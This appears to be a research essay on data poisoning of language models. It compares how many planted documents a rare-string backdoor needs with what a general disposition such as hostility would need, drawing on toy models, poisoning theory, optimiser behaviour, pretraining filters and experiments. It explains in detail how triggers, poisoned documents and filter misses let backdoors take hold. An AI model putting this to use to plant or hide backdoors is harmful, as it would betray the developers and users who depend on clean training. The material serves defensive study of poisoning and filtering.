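# Why language models learn rare-trigger backdoors from few documents, and whether general dispositions need more

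## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models learn from more public web text than anyone could read, and anyone who publishes a web page can add to it. Data poisoning means deliberately placing documents in that text to teach a model an unwanted behaviour. Researchers used to measure such attacks by their share of the training data. Then Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents pairing a rare string with gibberish could make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever the string appeared. Those documents held about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

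A different set of 250 documents might have no string in common but each be hostile in its own way, such as a forum rant, a cruel story or a page of threats. If these were scattered through a web corpus of hundreds of millions of ordinary documents, few people would expect a model trained on it to turn out hostile. The usual explanation is that no other documents show what should follow the rare string, so nothing counteracts the 250 that contain it, whereas 250 hostile documents would have to outweigh millions that show people being civil and honest. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and the part about hostility is only a thought experiment until someone tests it.

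### What training does with a document

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it as training the model to predict what comes next, given the opening of a document such as a book or a forum thread. The model predicts one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of 1/2 and about 6.9 for a probability of 1/1,000.

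This procedure updates the parameters in the same way whether a document is hostile or civil, making that document's own continuation more likely. When documents share a feature but continue differently, their updates oppose each other. Competing evidence here means the training documents that contain the same feature as the harmful ones but show the opposite behaviour.

A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example conversations, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Post-training might erase or preserve what the model learned from a pretraining document, which complicates any claim about pretraining data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

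### Backdoors and dispositions

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* as one that makes a model perform a behaviour of the attacker's choosing on inputs that follow a certain pattern, and a *backdoor pattern* as the change or insertion that sets the behaviour off. Both definitions assume an adversary, but a backdoor could also arise by accident, because training processes a document the same way whether an attacker planted it or a stranger posted it in good faith.

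The trigger can also be ordinary text rather than an odd string. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) uses the name Michael in most of its experiments, and in another uses a whole system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A topic or a style of writing could also be a trigger. Triggers differ in how many other documents contain them. A made-up string may occur nowhere else, while the name Michael is common on the web.

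Researchers usually score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the fraction of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. They also have to check inputs without the trigger, because a model that produces gibberish all the time has no backdoor.

A disposition is a tendency, such as hostility or deceit, that shows across many unrelated inputs. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, defines dispositions as a model's "stable tendencies to behave in particular ways", such as refusing dangerous requests and accepting shutdown. Marks and colleagues tie such tendencies to personas. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, drawn from the real and fictional people in its training text, and post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues,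 2026) defines the alignment prior of a base model, which has not been post-trained, as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws from when a prompt casts it as a particular persona.

This complicates the usual explanation because it makes the opposing documents harder to count. If an assistant's disposition depends mostly on how the training text portrays AI systems, a million polite letters between humans may do little to outweigh a few thousand stories about treacherous AI systems. "Millions of documents that show the opposite" could therefore be far too high an estimate.

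Backdoors and dispositions also overlap. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code. Conditional misalignment is misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the context of the harmful training examples, so a model with it has something very like a bad disposition that a trigger activates.

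### What a filter lets through

A pretraining filter removes harmful documents before training starts. In the simplest design, a classifier scores every document for harmfulness, and the developer drops everything above a threshold. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) applied this design to text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Running a good classifier over a whole corpus takes a lot of compute, so designers look for ways to use less. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for dangerous biology. It first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, then sends only documents with two or more of those terms to a small classifier, which judges what the text is about.

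Developers usually combine filtering with other safeguards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a model whose developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text and then ran separate post-training for safety.

Every threshold discards some harmless documents and lets some harmful ones through. A harmful document that gets through is called a missed document, or false negative, and it teaches the model like any other text. *DETER* (2026) combines the filtering of medical text with training that suppresses medical knowledge, and it notes that the suppression acts on missed documents only if its effects generalise beyond the documents it used. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) keeps harmful documents in the corpus and attaches written reflections to them, but missed documents get no reflection. Its audit sampled only documents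 that the classifier had flagged, so it gave no count of the misses. Counting them would require searching the much larger set of documents that passed. Good labels are hard to obtain even for flagged documents, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) lists this difficulty as a common criticism of data filtering.

How much a filter designer should worry about the poisoned documents a filter misses depends on whether the harm is determined by their number or by their share of the training data. Earlier pretraining attacks assumed control of 0.1% of the training data, which in a training set of 260 billion tokens is about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. A designer can ignore a few hundred misses if they believe that harm starts somewhere around that level, but not if they believe that it starts at 250 documents.

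The two views also have different implications for filtering as corpora grow. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus has 500 million documents, 1% of them are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those. The filter misses 50,000 harmful documents, or about 0.01% of what remains. If the corpus doubles with the same mix and the same filter, the share stays at 0.01% but the number missed rises to 100,000. The filter remains as effective as before if the share determines the effect, but it has to improve whenever the corpus grows if the absolute number does.

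In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite Souly and colleagues' result as evidence that small absolute amounts of malicious text can influence a model. They conclude that developers must either accept that the filter will miss some documents or throw away useful data. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered, throwing away more data to miss fewer documents.

But findings about poisoned documents may not apply to documents that a filter misses. The 250 poisoned documents all contained one string that ordinary text did not use, whereas a few hundred missed documents may have nothing in common except that a classifier got them wrong. How strict a filter must be may also depend on what it is meant to remove. Shilov and colleagues worry about dangerous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that knowledge behaves differently from propensities such as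 toxicity, because a precise fact comes from a small subset of the training documents, while a model can be toxic without knowing anything in particular. If they are right, a designer could need a very strict filter for instructions for making weapons and a looser one for toxicity.

### The claim in three parts

The usual explanation makes three claims that evidence can check one by one:

- (a) A rare trigger needs a roughly fixed number of documents, however large the corpus.
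- (b) A general disposition needs a number of documents that grows with the corpus.
- (c) The cause of the difference is competing evidence, and not something else about the two cases, such as how simple the behaviour is.

The intuition behind (a) predates the 250-document result. *BFClass* (2021), a work on attacks against text classifiers, suggested that a trigger that is rare in the corpus should need a lower poisoning rate (the fraction of the training set that is poisoned). Part (a) goes further, because if the required number of poisoned documents is fixed, the required rate keeps falling towards zero as the corpus grows.

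Researchers can test this by holding the number of poisoned documents constant and adding clean text. Dilution, the weakening of a learned item as more unrelated training data is added, would count against (a). But developers tend to enlarge the model and the corpus together, and larger models can learn from fewer examples. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant across model sizes, dilution could be absent, or the larger model's better learning could be offsetting it.

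Testing part (b) requires the same experiment without a trigger. Hostility comes in degrees, and 250 hostile documents might shift a model by an amount too small to measure, so the claim has to specify a level, such as hostile replies to 5% of ordinary questions. It then predicts that the number of documents needed to reach that level rises with the size of the corpus. The number could rise in strict proportion or more slowly. The more slowly it rises, the less someone filtering a very large corpus can rely on harmful text being only a small share of it.

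Part (c) is the hardest to establish, because the opening contrast changes two things at once. Gibberish after a rare string has no competing evidence, but it is also about as simple as a behaviour can be. Souly and colleagues leave open whether data requirements grow with the complexity of the behaviour. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked on the study, adds in its own account that previous work had found it harder to plant insecure code or to bypass safety guardrails than to plant gibberish. An explanation based on simplicity would therefore predict the opening contrast just as well. The two explanations come apart only in the cases that the contrast leaves out:

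| Planted behaviour | Documents needed if competing evidence is the cause | Documents needed if simplicity is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare string | Few, fixed | Few |
| Gibberish everywhere | Grows with the corpus | Few |
| Hostility after a rare string | Few, fixed | Many |
| Hostility everywhere | Grows with the corpus | Many |

The middle two rows are the informative ones. Both causes could also operate together. Hostility behind a rare string would then need more documents than gibberish does, but that number would still not grow with the corpus. Clarke and colleagues raise the further possibility that clean text does more than compete or dilute. Clean examples that resemble the harmful ones but lack the trigger supply a contrast, which may help the model attach the behaviour to the trigger.

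Missed documents fall somewhere between the two ends. Filter errors have causes, so the missed documents can have features in common. For example, a classifier trained without examples of a certain slang may miss most of the harmful text written in it. The important quantity is the harmful share within a context, which is the number of harmful documents with a given feature divided by the number of all documents with that feature. If a filter misses 300 harmful documents on one topic, they make up 75% of the training data on that topic if it has 400 documents in total, but only 0.01% if it has 3 million.

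*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) separates trigger-based attacks from false documents that need no activation cue and influence any response on their topic. Under the broader definition of a trigger, however, the topic itself is the cue. Such documents can change a model's answers about the topic. It is unclear whether a few hundred harmful documents would make the model misbehave whenever their topic or style appears, as a trigger would, or whether ordinary documents with the same topic or style would outweigh them, as they would scattered noise.

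The evidence on (a), (b) and (c) comes from learning theory, pretraining experiments with and without triggers, and studies of how models memorise rare text. The closest evidence on missed documents comes from experiments that use topics, styles or names as triggers, fine-tuning studies, and audits of what real filters let through.

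## Theory: what sets the price of a learned association

A model with only two parameters can show why learning a rare string and learning a general disposition might need such different amounts of text. It is only an illustration, since real language models have billions of parameters, and it can't predict how many documents they need. But it is simple enough that readers can trace each result to the assumption behind it, and so see which assumption to doubt.

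### Two parameters and one feature

Suppose a model reads a document and outputs a single number measuring how strongly it shows some unwanted behaviour. The output is w + u·t, where t is 1 if the document contains a particular feature and 0 if it does not. The parameter w is how much of the behaviour the model shows regardless of what it reads, and u is how much the feature adds. The training target is 0 for clean text and δ for harmful text. Harmful documents, all of which contain the feature, make up a fraction ε of the corpus. Clean documents with the feature make up a fraction q, and the remaining documents are clean and lack the feature.

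Under squared loss, the penalty on each document is the square of the gap between the output and what the text calls for. The average penalty is then

ε(w + u − δ)² + q(w + u)² + (1 − ε − q)w²

The last term is smallest when w = 0. The first two terms depend only on the sum w + u, and u can bring that sum to any value, so nothing pulls w away from zero. The best value of the sum satisfies ε(w + u − δ) + q(w + u) = 0, which gives

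response to the feature = δ · ε/(ε + q)

The fraction ε/(ε + q) is the harmful share within a context. If k harmful and m clean documents contain the feature, this share equals k/(k + m). The number of documents without the feature doesn't affect it.

Here is what 250 harmful documents would do in a corpus of 500 million:

| Feature | Clean documents that contain it | Response, as a share of δ |
|---|---|---|
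| A string found nowhere else | 0 | 100% |
| An obscure topic | 1,000 | 20% |
| An ordinary topic | 500,000 | 0.05% |
| Something present in every document | about 500 million | 0.00005% |

If the corpus doubles with the same mix of clean text, the first row stays at 100% and the others fall by about half. In the last row t is always 1, so the effects of w and u cannot be separated, but their sum is still εδ. Bringing that sum to 5% of δ would take 25 million harmful documents, or 50 million in a corpus twice as large. So in the small model, changing only q gives both part (a) of the usual explanation (a fixed count for a unique trigger) and part (b) in its strictest form (a count that grows in proportion to the corpus).

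Language models train on a logarithmic penalty rather than a squared one, but the result is much the same. If the output is the probability of misbehaving, the average penalty is smallest when the probability after the feature equals ε/(ε + q). A model that samples from its predictions would then misbehave on that share of triggered inputs. If it always picked the most likely continuation instead, it would switch from never misbehaving to always misbehaving as the share passed one half. The measured attack success rate can therefore depend on how the tester generates text.

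### Learning one example at a time

The formula gives the point where training would eventually converge. A few hundred documents in a single pass through a corpus may not bring a model to that point, so the speed of learning also matters.

Gradient descent changes u in proportion to the error on the current document multiplied by t. On a clean document without the feature t is 0, so u does not move. On a harmful document u closes some fraction η of the remaining gap to δ, assuming that the surrounding clean text keeps w near zero. After n harmful examples

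u = δ(1 − (1 − η)^n)

With η = 0.01, the response reaches 63% of δ after 100 examples, 92% after 250 and 99% after 500. The expression doesn't depend on the number of clean steps between examples, so a corpus ten times larger would give the same figures.

The choice of η makes these figures resemble the result of Souly and colleagues, whose attacks failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. With η = 0.001, 250 examples would reach only 22%. The learning curve shows how learning an association could depend on the number of examples, but it doesn't predict how many are needed.

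A clean document that contains the feature multiplies u by 1 − η, which undoes some of the learning. If nine such documents arrive for every harmful one, u fluctuates around a tenth of δ, consistent with the formula.

### What happens if clean text erodes the association

All of this assumes that unrelated text leaves u exactly where it was. Suppose instead that every clean document shrinks u by a tiny fraction λ. If the harmful documents are evenly spaced with M clean ones between each pair, u settles near

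δ · η/(η + λM)

This has the same shape as before, except that sheer volume of unrelated text now does what competing evidence did. With 250 harmful documents, η = 0.01 and λ at one part in a hundred million, the response just after the last harmful document looks like this:

| Clean documents in the corpus | Response, as a share of δ |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 91% |
| 25 million | 85% |
| 250 million | 50% |
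| 2.5 billion | 10% |

Learning the association depends on the number of poisoned documents as long as the gap M stays well below η/λ, which here is a million documents. Beyond that point, it depends on their rate. An experimenter who compared only the first two rows would see almost no effect of corpus size and might reasonably report that the required number of poisoned documents is constant, which would be wrong for the last row. A constant count over the tested range is therefore weaker evidence about much larger corpora than it looks.

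Erosion could come from weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives the training settings for a set of small language models. The smallest trained for 66,090 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that peaked at 0.000627 and fell to a tenth of that. With the usual form of weight decay, a parameter that received no gradient would lose roughly 90% of its value over that run. This figure doesn't estimate how fast a backdoor fades, because a real association is spread across many parameters that other text keeps in use, but it is a reason not to assume that λ is zero. Studies of memorisation are a better guide than this kind of calculation because they have measured dilution directly.

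### What the theorems assume

Statisticians have studied backdoors geometrically. They treat each input as a point in a high-dimensional space and a trigger as a shift of that point in some direction. The variation in clean data along that direction then plays the role of q.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who shifts a fixed fraction of the training inputs by the same vector, the trigger, and gives them all a label the attacker chooses. The attack counts as successful if, as the data grow, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs stays within a constant factor of a clean model's error. When the clean data are Gaussian, the best direction for a trigger of a given size is the one in which the clean data vary least, and the trigger's squared size must grow at least as fast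 as the logarithm of the number of examples for the attack to succeed. When the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size in that direction succeeds. The paper also proves a version of the second result for generative models.

A string that never appears in ordinary text is a natural counterpart to a direction in which clean data never vary. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this case in one experiment. They trained an image generator to draw handwritten digits on request, and added a new label that no clean image carried, pairing it with sevens that had a small square in the corner. The generator learned to draw the marked sevens for the new label and still drew the ordinary digits properly.

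But this theory supports less of the usual explanation than it seems to, because it holds the poisoned fraction fixed, whereas 250 documents are a vanishing fraction of a growing corpus. Wang and colleagues' upper bound on the triggered error includes the model's ordinary error divided by the poisoned fraction. If that fraction shrinks in inverse proportion to corpus size, the bound is useful only if the ordinary error shrinks even faster. They acknowledge this gap and conjecture that the answer depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

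Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reached a similar conclusion about trigger direction in a setting closer to modern practice, where the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples. They also assume Gaussian data, a fixed poisoned fraction and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, and they study linear models with regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. Under squared loss, the most effective trigger lies along the direction of least variance, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract it. Low-variance triggers were also more effective on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, when they poisoned 5% of its data.

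In the simplest case they solve, their formula can be rearranged to resemble the one above. For a small poisoned fraction φ, the response to the trigger is roughly proportional to φ/(φ + c). The quantity c rises with the variance of clean data along the trigger and with regularisation strength, and falls as the trigger gets larger. Regularisation keeps c above zero even when clean data have no variance along the trigger, so in this theory the poisoned fraction still matters in that case.

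*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) takes up the question Wang and colleagues left open and proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The attacker must know the training method, the number of training examples and a limit on how large the clean inputs can be, and must be free to make the poisoned example very large. For linear classifiers, the poisoned example's required size includes a term proportional to the number of clean examples multiplied by their greatest overlap with the poisoned direction. If that overlap is zero, the term is zero and the required size no longer depends on the number of clean examples. The paper also shows that a linear model poisoned in such an unused direction behaves exactly like the clean model on clean inputs.

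This result does not imply that one web page could backdoor a language model, because an author cannot scale up a document the way the theorem scales up a vector. Peinemann and colleagues also describe an earlier result by Manoj and Blum that fits part (a) better. For linear classifiers with more dimensions than the clean data use, the number of poisoned examples it gives depends on the number of dimensions and the error the attacker will accept, but not on the size of the training set.

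Corpus size drops out of the one-example theorem but not out of Flynn and colleagues' formula, partly because the two define the loss differently. Peinemann and colleagues add up the loss over all examples and set a fixed penalty against the total. Flynn and colleagues average the loss, so their penalty in effect grows with the corpus. In the two-parameter model with a unique trigger, a fixed penalty on the total gives a response of the form k/(k + constant), while a penalty on the average gives k/(k + constant × corpus size). As in the erosion problem, the response to a unique trigger depends on the count of examples if whatever pulls u back towards zero stays equally strong as the corpus grows, and on their rate if it gets stronger.

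Linear models also cannot build new features, which is much of what neural networks do. Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a single artificial neuron that can learn one feature in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. In the linear model, the attack approaches its maximum effect as e/(e + 2), where e is the poisoned fraction multiplied by the square of the trigger's size. When the neuron can learn a feature, the relevant quantity depends on the fourth power of the trigger's size instead of the square. If the poisoned fraction is cut a hundredfold, the trigger then needs to be only about 3.2 times as large for the same effect, compared with ten times as large in the linear model. In effect, the neuron learns from the poisoned data to detect the trigger, which it would never learn from clean data alone.

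Seddik and Seddik present this as a possible explanation for Souly and colleagues' near-constant count, but it is only a partial one. In their equations, adding clean data still weakens the attack if the trigger stays the same size. Their main experiments also poisoned 1% to 36% of one class, thousands of times the fractions at issue in pretraining. As in the other theories, a trigger is easier to learn along directions of low variance, and in the limit of zero variance a trigger of any size would work. This follows from their equations, although Seddik and Seddik describe the effect of variance the other way round in their commentary.

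### Curvature, and directions that clean text leaves free

Halder and colleagues offer a more general way to see the difference between a trigger and a disposition. They suppose that training on clean data has reached a minimum of the loss, and ask how far the minimum moves if a small fraction ε of the data comes from somewhere else. The answer is approximately

−εH⁻¹g

Here g, the push from the contamination, is the difference between the gradients of the new data and the clean data at the old minimum. H measures how steeply the clean loss curves upwards in each direction. Because g is multiplied by the inverse of H, the same push moves the parameters less in directions where the clean loss curves more steeply. The resulting damage to performance on clean data grows with ε².

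This result requires H to have positive curvature in every direction, so clean data must constrain everything the model could learn. A unique trigger breaks that condition. Halder and colleagues do not make this point, but it follows from applying their formula to the two-parameter model. The formula moves u by δ·ε/q, which agrees with δ·ε/(ε + q) when harmful documents are a small minority of those with the feature. As q approaches 0, the predicted movement grows without limit. At q = 0 no clean document affects u, so the curvature in that direction is zero and H has no inverse. Only the harmful documents then determine u, and they move it to δ however small a fraction of the corpus they are.

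Training also stops after a finite time, which matters more for loosely held directions. Halder and colleagues approximate the movement along a direction near the end of training as the push multiplied by (1 − e^(−hT))/h, where h is the curvature and T is the training time. If hT is large, this factor is close to 1/h, so the contamination's effect depends on its share ε but not on T. If hT is small, the factor is close to T, so the effect depends on ε × T. With a constant batch size and learning rate, T is proportional to the size of the corpus, so ε × T is proportional to the number of harmful documents.

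That is again an inference from their formula, not a result they state. But it gives a version of the usual explanation that doesn't require a feature to be perfectly unique. Whether the model learns an association should depend on the share of training documents that teach it where clean text constrains the model firmly, and on the number of those documents where clean text hardly constrains it, with a gradual change in between. The approximation only describes small movements near the end of training, so it cannot establish that a real backdoor behaves this way.

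Real networks seem to have many loosely held directions. Halder and colleagues estimated the curvature of a language model with 168 million parameters after it had trained on up to 3 billion tokens. The fraction of directions with curvature below a given level was roughly proportional to the cube root of that level, so lowering the level a thousandfold would still leave about a tenth as many directions below it. Halder and colleagues mark part of the range as numerically unreliable, and they do not identify which directions respond to rare strings.

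They also solved a model in which each training example informs just one of many coordinates. When examples are scarce relative to coordinates, a typical coordinate has only a few clean examples, and a single harmful one can dominate it. When examples are plentiful, every coordinate gets many of both kinds, which dilutes the harm on each to the share ε. For one assumed frequency of extreme values, and with the best limit on those values, the total damage grows as the square root of ε in the first case and in proportion to ε in the second. The harm from a given fraction of bad data therefore depends on how much clean data informs the same coordinates.

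Halder and colleagues developed the theory after pretraining models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text. They varied the share of tokens that came from poisoned conversations, in which a fixed trigger preceded either gibberish or French. They then compared each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, with that of a matched clean model on held-out clean text. The increase in perplexity followed an approximate power law, Cε^a. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with training time and model size, whereas the smooth theory predicts exactly 2. They suggest that the loosely held directions explain this difference.

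These runs provide little evidence about part (a), because the power law describes damage to ordinary text rather than how often the trigger works, and because the poisoned shares were larger than in backdoor studies. They are evidence against one feature of the two-parameter model, in which harmful documents with a unique trigger leave w at zero and do no damage to ordinary text. In the real runs, such documents did some damage. Part of it could have occurred because each poisoned model had the same token budget as its clean counterpart and so saw slightly less clean text. Any remaining damage would mean that what the model learns from the poison is not fully separate from what it uses on ordinary text.

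### How the optimiser treats rare features

The updates described so far use plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, traced much of Adam's advantage on language to rare words. When they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, gradient descent made little or no progress at predicting the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on tokens of every frequency. They reproduced the effect with images by adding about 10,000 new classes of five examples each to a dataset of handwritten digits.

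Their simplest explanation treats each class as a separate problem weighted by its frequency. Gradient descent moves each class's parameters in proportion to that frequency. Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component, moves them the same distance whether the class is common or rare.

Kunstner and colleagues studied rare tokens that a model has to predict, whereas a trigger is a rare token in the model's input. The same mechanism should still apply to any parameter that receives gradients only from triggered documents, such as those that represent a token found nowhere else. Halder and colleagues used AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay, and with their settings the optimiser's record of past squared gradients halves about every 14 steps. If hundreds of steps separate two poisoned documents, the record of the first has practically vanished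 when the second arrives, and the optimiser scales up even a faint gradient. By the standard update rule, one exposure would then move such a parameter by nearly six times the learning rate in total, almost regardless of the gradient's size.

This reduces the number of documents needed to learn a rare trigger, but it does not explain why the requirement would be a count rather than a share of the training data. Plain gradient descent already gives a count in the two-parameter model, because the frequency of harmful documents multiplied by the number of steps is the number of harmful documents. Adam changes η. Kunstner and colleagues mention an exception that fits this reading. Gradient descent is not slow on rare classes if the examples barely overlap, because it then learns each example independently.

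### Why attackers chose rare words

The practice of using rare words as triggers goes back at least to Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. Their stated reasons for using rare words are that the attack is harder to notice and more likely to survive fine-tuning, not that it needs fewer poisoned documents. The attacker alters a model's parameters directly and publishes the result, and a victim then fine-tunes the model on clean data. A common word would set off the behaviour in unrelated text, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite the backdoor. A rare word hardly appears in the fine-tuning data, so the parameters that represent it get a gradient close to zero and barely change.

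Kurita and colleagues were therefore concerned with how to keep an association, not how many examples it takes to create one. Both depend on how much clean text contains the trigger. They also give the condition for interference. To a first approximation, a fine-tuning step weakens the backdoor if its gradient points against the gradient that would strengthen it, and leaves the backdoor unchanged if the two gradients are at right angles.

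Two of their experiments are relevant to the small model. In one, they used the names of five technology companies as triggers in a classifier of film reviews. The classifier labelled every negative review containing the triggers as positive, and was 92% accurate on clean text. Company names are not rare in general, but film reviews seldom mention them. If that is why the attack survived, what matters is how often the trigger appears in the data that could overwrite the association.

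The other experiment supports the idea of erosion. With rare words as triggers, the flip rate was 100% under the default settings, but raising the fine-tuning learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 lowered it to 65%. The fine-tuning data contained few if any examples that contradicted the triggers, so something other than competing evidence must have caused most of the weakening.

### Where the small model could mislead

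In the small model, the trigger is a single feature that is either present or absent. Many real triggers are phrases made of common tokens, and each token has plenty of competing evidence even if the whole phrase has none. Suppose a trigger consists of two tokens, each of which appears without the other in a fraction p of clean documents, and the model can only add up a separate contribution from each token. The best response is then δ·ε/(ε + p/2). If each token appears without the other in a million clean documents, 250 poisoned documents produce a response of 0.05% of δ.

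A model with a feature for the combination would reach δ. So the amount of poison a phrase needs depends on whether the network already represents the phrase as a unit, or learns to during training. In Seddik and Seddik's analysis, poison can cause a model to build a feature it would not otherwise have, but that feature is a neuron that responds to the square of one quantity, which is much simpler than a language model recognising a phrase. A phrase that occurs nowhere else may still share a representation with similar phrases that are common, in which case counting exact matches in a corpus would understate q.

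Sharing between features also affects what clean text does. If the two-parameter model saw only harmful documents, w and u would receive identical updates and each would end at δ/2, so the model would show half the behaviour even without the trigger. Clean documents without the trigger bring w back to zero and shift the whole effect to u. This does not weaken the backdoor in the small model, but in a real network the same clean text might both make the behaviour more specific to the trigger and weaken the trigger's effect.

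*SilentCall* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which clean data did keep a backdoor conditional on its trigger. The researchers planted a hidden tool call (a request from the model to outside software) in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered inputs. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data, and installation became common from about 1,000. Installation showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

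This agrees with the count-based learning curve, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, too little to reveal slow erosion. But the curve's shape doesn't match. The small model predicts a smooth rise, with partial backdoors at intermediate counts, whereas in *SilentCall* the number of poisoned examples determined whether a run installed the backdoor but not how strong it became. Close to the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed.

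The gap between 250 documents and 750 examples might also mean that some behaviours need more examples than others. It is weak evidence for that, because the two experiments differ in training stage and language model as well as in behaviour. The small model can fit such differences by varying η. Reaching 90% of δ takes about 230 examples when η is 0.01 and about 770 when it is 0.003, and neither number depends on the corpus. But the small model does not explain why gibberish should have a larger η than a tool call, so it cannot rule out simplicity, the rival explanation in part (c).

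For a disposition, the most doubtful assumption is that the relevant feature is present in every document. If the feature is something like "an AI system is speaking", as Marks and colleagues' account of personas would allow, q is only the fraction of clean documents in which an AI system speaks. With 50,000 such documents in the corpus, about 2,600 hostile ones would bring the response to 5% of δ, compared with 25 million if all 500 million documents count. This calculation cannot determine which documents a network treats as being about the same thing.

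## Pretraining experiments with a planted trigger

In the two-parameter model, a trigger that appears nowhere else takes a fixed number of documents to learn, as long as unrelated text barely erodes what the model has learned. Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of this in real pretraining, which produced the 250-document figure. They trained 72 language models from scratch, mixing a few hundred poisoned documents into very different amounts of clean text.

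### Seventy-two models

Zhang and colleagues (2024) had earlier let the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data and trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. In practice, developers train larger models on more text. Souly and colleagues used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb known as Chinchilla-optimal training. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the recommended amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran each combination with three random seeds.

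Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after the trigger and measured this behaviour through perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity than coherent text. Each model continued 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger at the end, and the researchers compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably degraded by that point. The comparison rules out models that write badly all the time. But unlike an attack success rate, the average rise doesn't measure what fraction of the triggered passages ended in gibberish.

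With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 or 500 it worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Here is what 250 documents amounted to in five of the eight set-ups:

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Average gap between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million (half data) | 6 billion | 0.007% | 24 million tokens |
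| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

If success had depended on the share of poisoned documents in the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 of them to match the 600-million-parameter model in the second row. During training, models that had trained on the same number of poisoned documents had also learned the backdoor to a similar degree, even though the larger ones had trained on far more clean text by then. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all the models overlapped throughout training.

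The "near-constant" requirement could still grow slowly with corpus size. Souly and colleagues tried only three doses, so their final results place the required number somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. The largest corpus was 43 times the size of the smallest, so a requirement that grew as the fifth root of corpus size would have roughly doubled, say from 110 documents to 234, without changing any of the final results. The overlapping training curves make even that much growth less likely, and the final results rule out growth in proportion to the corpus.

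### Model size and corpus size

The largest models were trained on the largest corpora, so if larger models learn more readily from poisoned documents, that could have hidden some of the effect of dilution. In a separate study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of various sizes on poisoned datasets and found that larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, the relationship was statistically significant for two of the datasets, one that taught models to answer harmful questions and one that steered the sentiment of their answers. Larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 seemed less susceptible, however, so the pattern may not be general.

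An earlier experiment in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) was consistent with the main trend. It tested 100 poisoned examples on models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified triggered inputs at more than twice the rate of the smallest model.

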